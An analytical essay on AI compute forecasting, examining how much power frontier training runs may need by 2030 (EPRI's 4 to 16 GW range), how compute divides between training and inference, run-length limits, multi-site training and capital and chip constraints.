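In 2025, Anthropic had about $4.5 billion of revenue and spent about $2.7 billion on inference, so it earned $1.67 per dollar of inference. At that ratio, inference in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic's total computing expense for the quarter. Anthropic must therefore have earned more per dollar of inference than before. If it earned twice as much per dollar, inference was about half of the computing expense. Revenue per dollar of inference would have had to rise 2.6-fold, to about $4.30, for inference to have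 stayed at 40%.

Some increase is likely, because the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls quickly, as Epoch AI argues in a reply to Ord. But Anthropic also bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing that quarter. Inference's share has probably risen to half or more, although the accounts don't prove it.

Better hardware limits how far inference's share of chips needs to rise. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in the year to late 2026, compared with 2.6x for ordinary computing capacity. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, and measures how much agent work the chips could do, not how many were doing it. If demand for agents also grew 4.6x, companies could have met it without giving inference a larger share of their chips.

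The 2026 evidence is consistent with a loose version of Erdil's prediction, in which neither research nor inference is ten times the size of the other. But this version would allow inference to take anything from 10% to 90% of the total, so it can't replace data on actual use.

### Which forecasts need the split

Total power capacity can be projected without knowing what the chips are used for, because chip sales, factory output and capital spending cover all AI chips, and a chip needs the same power connection whether it trains a model or answers questions. EPRI projects the total first and then discusses how it is divided among uses. While computing power is scarce, companies may also meet a rise in customer demand by moving chips from research, which wouldn't immediately increase the total.

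Forecasts of electricity use need to separate training from inference, because inference servers may spend more time idle. Under Berkeley's 2026 assumptions, the same chips would use a fifth less electricity if inference grew from half of the total to 80%.

Forecasters who start from the number of users also need to know the split, and which kinds of inference people use. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. If a billion people each sent ten such messages a day, the average draw would be only 250 megawatts, about 1% of the AI capacity running at the end of 2025. Agents could change this result, because at the IEA's estimate of 50 watt-hours per task, the same electricity would cover 120 million agent tasks a day.

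The split between training and inference also affects where companies build. A large training run needs many closely connected chips, while separate data centres can each answer their own users' questions. According to a US Department of Energy report cited by EPRI, operators could send many requests to regions with spare power or more renewable energy if users didn't need an immediate response. A grid planner who expects mostly inference can therefore plan for smaller and more flexible sites than one who expects several developers to train models at gigawatt scale.

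## Why single training runs can grow faster than the total

The largest known training run of early 2025 used only about 1% of the world's AI power capacity. A developer can make a run that small several times larger by giving it more of the existing chips, so the power used by single runs can grow faster than the total for years. This can't continue indefinitely, because no run can use more power than all AI chips together.

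### The trend in training power

EPRI estimates a training run's power demand from the hardware its developer disclosed, and counts the whole data centre at peak load. Among the ten models that had used the most computation at the time of their release, power demand has grown 2.1x a year over about 15 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.3x. EPRI's baseline of 2.2x a year comes from a narrower set of five models.

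GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 22 MW. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used the Colossus data centre in Memphis when its capacity was about 150 MW. That is growth of 6.8x in 23 months, or 2.7x a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and xAI built its data centre unusually fast. EPRI's fitted trend gives only about 80 MW for the start of 2025, even after an upward adjustment to represent the largest runs instead of the average of the top five.

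Data on AI supercomputers show slightly slower growth, with the power capacity of the leading systems rising 1.95x a year, according to EPRI. Epoch AI projects that if this rough doubling continues, the largest system would need 9 GW in 2030. These data measure power more directly, but they include machines used mainly for scientific research.

### How EPRI gets to 4 to 16 GW

The computation in the largest runs has grown about 4x a year, roughly twice as fast as their power. More efficient chips explain part of the difference, and longer runs explain the rest. A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips to do the same computation, so:

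growth in a run's power = growth in its computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

When computation grows 4x a year, while efficiency improves 1.4x and run length grows 1.26x, power grows 2.27x a year. This is close to the measured trend.

For the forecast, EPRI assumes that each year computation will keep growing 4.2x, run length will grow only 1.1x to 1.2x, and efficiency will improve 1.33x to 1.52x. The higher efficiency figure includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which could double efficiency once over five years. The table shows the result for each combination.

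| Growth in efficiency | Growth in run length | Growth in a run's power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33x | 1.1x | 2.9x |
| 1.33x | 1.2x | 2.6x |
| 1.52x | 1.1x | 2.5x |
| 1.52x | 1.2x | 2.3x |

EPRI also allows for uncertainty in computation growth, with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. It draws random values for all three inputs and gets a median of 2.6x a year, with 80% of the results between 2.2x and 2.9x. Starting from 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, five years of growth at the two ends of that 80% range gives 4.1 GW and 16.4 GW, which rounds to the published forecast of 4 to 16 GW by 2030. (EPRI's text gives the starting point as "around 100 MW", which would produce 5 to 21 GW.) Three years of growth from 80 MW gives about 1 to 2 GW at the start of 2028.

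Most of this range lies above the historical 2.2x because EPRI expects run length to grow more slowly, so developers would need more chips at once. But the inputs aren't independent. Epoch AI points out that a limit on run length could slow the growth of computation rather than speed up the growth of power. If developers kept expanding their clusters at the old rate, a run's power would still grow 2.2x a year, the bottom of the range.

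### How long a run can last

Most of the recent frontier runs whose length EPRI reports took around 100 days. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days, Meta's Llama 405B took 90 and Grok 3 may have taken about 120. Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run among recent large models, at 180 days. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020.

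Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains why this growth should stop. Suppose a developer must finish a model by a fixed date. An early start leaves more days for training, but a later start allows better chips and better training methods. Epoch AI's later estimates are that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year and that improved methods make each operation three times as useful. Each year of waiting therefore multiplies the useful work done per day by 1.35 × 3, or 4.05. If the developer can't change the hardware or methods after starting, a run of L years does useful work in proportion to:

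L ÷ 4.05^L

This is largest when L is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months (90% confidence interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, frontier runs would reach this length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

Developers may stop lengthening their runs well before nine months because, under the formula, the extra time adds relatively little. A 100-day run already achieves about 71% of the maximum useful work by the deadline. Extending it to 8.6 months would occupy the same cluster for five more months to do 1.4 times as much, and competitors could release several models in that time. But a developer who can add new chips or adopt better methods partway through loses less by starting early, so longer runs would make more sense for them.

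If run length stopped growing and computation still grew 4.2x a year, the power each run needs would have to grow 2.8x to 3.2x a year. If power instead kept growing at 2.2x a year, computation would grow only 2.9x to 3.3x. The second case seems more likely, because a developer can't quickly build a larger data centre to compensate for a shorter run.

### Runs since early 2025

There is very little evidence about the size of training runs after Grok 3. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5×10²⁶ operations, only slightly more than the 4×10²⁶ estimated for Grok 3. Companies have disclosed too little about later models to show whether the trend continued, paused or sped up. EPRI's forecast therefore relies on a trend whose last firm data point is nearly two years old.

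The computation used to train a developer's main model can also fall, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI had found better methods for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, and could use them to outperform GPT-4.5 with less computation. OpenAI probably hadn't developed these methods enough to use them at GPT-4.5's scale, and competition left it little time to do so. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more computation than GPT-4.5.

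Developers seem to have put experiments ahead of very large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You, who says companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said developers want to get the method right before they commit to a large run. On this account, the experiments of 2025 delayed very large runs but didn't replace them.

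*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a newer post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training takes about 1.3×10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 2×10²⁸ for those of 2028. The 2026 figure is 3.25 times Grok 3's. On Blackwell chips, which do about 47% more computing per watt, a run of that size lasting as long as Grok 3's would need roughly 330 MW. This fits EPRI's forecast growth rates, which give 260 to 400 MW for the middle of 2026.

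The post's 2028 figure is 40 times Grok 4's, or growth of 3.4x a year over three years. Under EPRI's assumptions about efficiency and run length, a run's power would then grow 1.9x to 2.3x a year. This is one commentator's estimate, but it suggests that the lower half of EPRI's range is more likely.

### Larger sites and larger fleets

Developers now have data centres that could hold much larger training runs than Grok 3's. According to Epoch AI, the record IT power at a single site has grown 2.3x a year since mid-2024. In November 2026 the largest site was Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with about 1,037 MW of IT power (Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW). Including cooling and power losses, New Carlisle can draw around 1.2 GW, eight times what Colossus could when xAI trained Grok 3.

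The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown faster, at 3.3x a year. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten observations. When it randomly varied their sizes and dates to reflect measurement error, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year.

These records show how much power developers could use for one run. Actual use can be lower because a company can divide a large site among several training jobs, experiments and customers. The first model trained at a site is also released some time after the site opens, so the power of known runs lags behind the record for sites.

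Growth in site power looks likely to slow. Epoch AI expects no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest planned site by power, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is growth of roughly 1.7x a year from New Carlisle in November 2026. A training run confined to one site could still grow faster than this for a while if it initially used only part of the site.

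Developers' total capacity has grown faster than the capacity of the largest single site. OpenAI's capacity (probably measured as IT power) grew about 3.1x a year between the end of 2023, when the company had 0.2 GW, and the end of 2025, when it had 1.9 GW. Halfway through that period it had 0.6 GW. Its computing power rose about 17-fold over those two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.74 million (Epoch AI).

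### How a run's share of the total changes

A run's share of total AI power changes each year by the ratio of the two growth factors:

share next year = share this year × (growth of the run ÷ growth of the total)

EPRI's figures for 2025 are about 0.1 GW for the largest training run and 10 GW for the total, so the run's share is 1%. If the largest run's power demand grows 2.2x a year and the total grows 1.64x, the share rises 1.34x a year. After five years, the largest run needs 5.2 GW out of 119 GW, or 4.3%. If its demand grows 2.9x a year instead, it needs 20.5 GW, or 17%.

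The next table repeats the calculation with 30 GW as the total, which is closer to the capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The last row also uses Grok 3's actual 150 MW. The total grows 1.64x a year in every case.

| Starting point | Share at the start | Share after five years, run growing 2.2x | Run growing 2.6x | Run growing 2.9x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GW of 10 GW | 1.0% | 4.3% | 10% | 17% |
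| 0.1 GW of 30 GW | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 0.15 GW of 30 GW | 0.5% | 2.2% | 5.0% | 8.6% |

The larger starting total leaves single runs much more room to grow. A run that starts at 0.5% of the world's AI capacity would take 18 years to use all of it if the run grew 2.2x a year, and just over nine years if it grew 2.9x. No developer controls all of that capacity, so in practice the limit comes much earlier.

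The largest run's share of total AI power demand can also fall. In 2025 the total more than doubled, from 13 GW to about 32 GW, while the largest known run stayed near 150 MW, so its share dropped from about 1.2% to 0.5%. If an undisclosed run was larger, the drop was smaller. The total can outgrow the largest run in a year when developers use their new chips for experiments and serving customers.

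The same formula works for computing power, as long as the efficiency of the chips in the run improves as quickly as that of the chips in the total. The efficiency gain then divides both growth factors by the same number and cancels out.

### Where the room comes from

A run's share of the total is the product of two smaller shares:

run's share of the world's chips = run's share of the developer's chips × developer's share of the world's chips

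Suppose a developer uses 10% of the world's AI chips and gives its largest training run 5% of its chips, or 0.5% of the world's. By giving the run half of its chips instead, the developer could make it ten times larger without buying more chips. If the total grew 1.64x a year, this tenfold increase in share would let the run grow 2.9x a year for about four years, or 2.2x a year for almost eight.

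How much more of its compute a developer can shift to a single run depends on how much its largest run already uses. xAI's run filled Colossus, so xAI could expand it further only by adding chips or using other sites. OpenAI could shift more, since it spent most of its 2024 research budget on experiments.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that developers could use this room to keep expanding training computation 5x a year for another one to two years, even if their total computing grew more slowly. It also estimates that the value of OpenAI's computing grows about 2.2x a year. If each dollar also buys 1.35 times as much computing every year, OpenAI's capacity grows about 3x a year. If its largest training run grows 5x a year, the share of its chips used by that run grows about 1.7x a year. Starting from 20%, that share would reach 57% after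 two years and exceed 100% after four.

A developer can also increase its share of the world's chips. OpenAI's capacity grew 3.2x in 2025, compared with 2.4x for all the AI chips sold. Over two years, however, OpenAI's share rose very little, even though its capacity tripled each year. Its capacity was about 8% of what those chips could support at the end of 2023, between 6% and 7% a year later, and between 8% and 9% at the end of 2025. The 2023 figure is probably too high, because that year's sales data leave out several chip makers.

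OpenAI's share of the total should grow more over the next two years. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If it reaches 12 GW by the end of that year, it will have grown 2.5x a year. The world total could then be about 100 GW, if companies add 30 GW in 2026 and somewhat more in 2027. After allowing for cooling and power losses, OpenAI would have about 17% of that total, twice its share at the end of 2025.

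### Joining sites for one run

A developer can't use half of its chips for one training run if those chips are at separate sites and can't work together. The largest planned site would draw about 2.7 GW in 2028, so a run of 4 GW in 2030, EPRI's low forecast, would need either a larger site or two connected ones. A run of 16 GW, the high forecast, would need about six sites of that size.

The simplest way to train across several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model, processes part of each batch of training data, and calculates how the model should change. The sites then exchange and combine these results before starting the next batch, and the chips sit idle if the exchange takes too long.

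Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* tests whether a developer could spread a 10 GW training run across many sites. In its example, the developer builds data centres next to 23 existing gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. One of these stations, in Maryland, produces only 2% of its potential output over a year. A 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable connects the sites.

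The 10 GW would power about 3.7 million chips, which could do 5×10²⁸ operations in around 100 days, 100 times as many as in Grok 4's training. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process, and Epoch AI aims to finish the exchange in a quarter of a second so that it lengthens the run by at most 5%.

An exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, just under the target. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring, and sending the results for the whole model takes another 0.19 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, those results come to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), sent over a link that carries 6 petabits per second. Such a link would carry 30 times as much data as a major transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost only about $410 million, compared with around $90 billion for the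 buildings and more than $150 billion for the servers.

Developers have tried this on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Google are building connected gigawatt-scale sites that could share a single run. Nobody is known to have trained a frontier model across dozens of distant sites, so the 10 GW example is still hypothetical.

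A single campus is still easier to run. Every extra link can fail, software must keep the sites synchronised, and a developer needs permits in many places. A future training method might also require more communication than long-distance links can handle. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest sites they can get power for, and to rely on linked sites mainly for runs above 10 GW.

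Joining sites lets one run use more chips, but it doesn't add chips to the world total. It mostly changes where the power is needed. A utility might have to supply 400 MW for part of a 10 GW run instead of the full 10 GW.

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that frontier runs would require 5 GW of networked data centres by 2027. Growth from 150 MW in early 2025 to 5 GW at the end of 2027 would be almost 3.5x a year, faster than EPRI's highest rate. A 5 GW run would need four sites the size of New Carlisle in late 2026, all training one model. That growth looks too fast, though a company with 12 GW could in principle do such a run with about a third of its chips.

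### When the room runs out

Epoch AI gives a simple example of how quickly leading developers could use up their room. It supposes that two developers together have 20% of the world's AI computing power, and that their capacity grows 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share rises by a third each year:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ = 84%

They would have about 40% of the total after two and a half years and all of it after 5.6 years. The five largest developers together had about 38% at the end of 2025, so if all five grew this fast, they would reach 100% in a little over three years.

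Neither case is a forecast, because other buyers would not simply give up their chips. Meta can earn more advertising revenue from its recommender systems, and governments and smaller companies want their own computing. The top developers would have to outbid these users for a growing share of new chips, so their growth would probably slow well before they had 80%.

The power of a developer's largest training run can grow faster than the total only while the developer's share of the world's chips is rising or the run is using a rising share of the developer's chips. Once neither share can rise, the run can grow only as fast as the total. Its power would then grow 1.5x to 2x a year instead of 2.2x to 2.9x, unless growth in the total increased to match.

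Faster total growth looks very hard to achieve. Epoch AI calculates that for computing capacity to keep growing 4x a year, capital spending would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, spending would eventually have to grow about 3.1x a year. It would reach $29 trillion in 2030, around a quarter of what the world economy produces today. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

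Chip production sets a similar limit, since even doubling annual additions every year would require more advanced wafers in 2030 than factories are likely to produce. Slower growth in training runs is therefore much more likely than a lasting increase in total growth. AI could still progress, since developers could train new models on the same chips and improve their methods.

### Limits that may apply sooner

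Competition between developers limits the size of each run. EPRI expects several large runs to happen at the same time. If five developers each needed 16 GW in 2030, their largest runs alone would use 80 GW, two thirds of EPRI's projected total of 120 GW. If the total instead started from 30 GW at the end of 2025 and grew at the same rate, it would reach about 217 GW, and the five runs would use 37% of it. At 4 GW each, they would use 9%.

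Those shares are hard to reconcile with how developers use their chips now. About half of a leading developer's computing serves customers, and experiments take most of the rest. If total AI power demand were 217 GW, a developer with a 20% share would have 43 GW. A 4 GW run would need 9% of this, which is plausible. A 16 GW run would need 37%, so the developer would have to suspend most of its experiments or turn away customers for months.

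Enlarging a training run is expensive when computing is scarce, because the chips it uses can't earn revenue immediately by serving customers. A company as short of computing as Anthropic was in 2026 will do it only if it expects the next model to earn more than the revenue it gives up by serving fewer customers in the meantime.

Changes in how developers train models could ease the conflict. Training reasoning models involves inference, which is easier to spread across sites than the initial training on text. A developer could do some of this inference at quiet times on chips that normally serve customers. The training run would then use more computation without a larger dedicated cluster.

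Longer construction times could also slow growth. Epoch AI's article on lead times estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, while building a data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also wait to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have $1 trillion of computing equipment around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. The value of its equipment would then grow by an average of about 1.5x a year instead of 2.2x.

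OpenAI's budget shows no sign of this slowdown yet. The company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But the projects that open in 2026 began when developers were smaller, so the longest delays would appear only later. These delays would also affect the total, because the same data centres and chip factories supply everyone. Single training runs could then keep growing faster than the total for a time, even as growth in both slowed.
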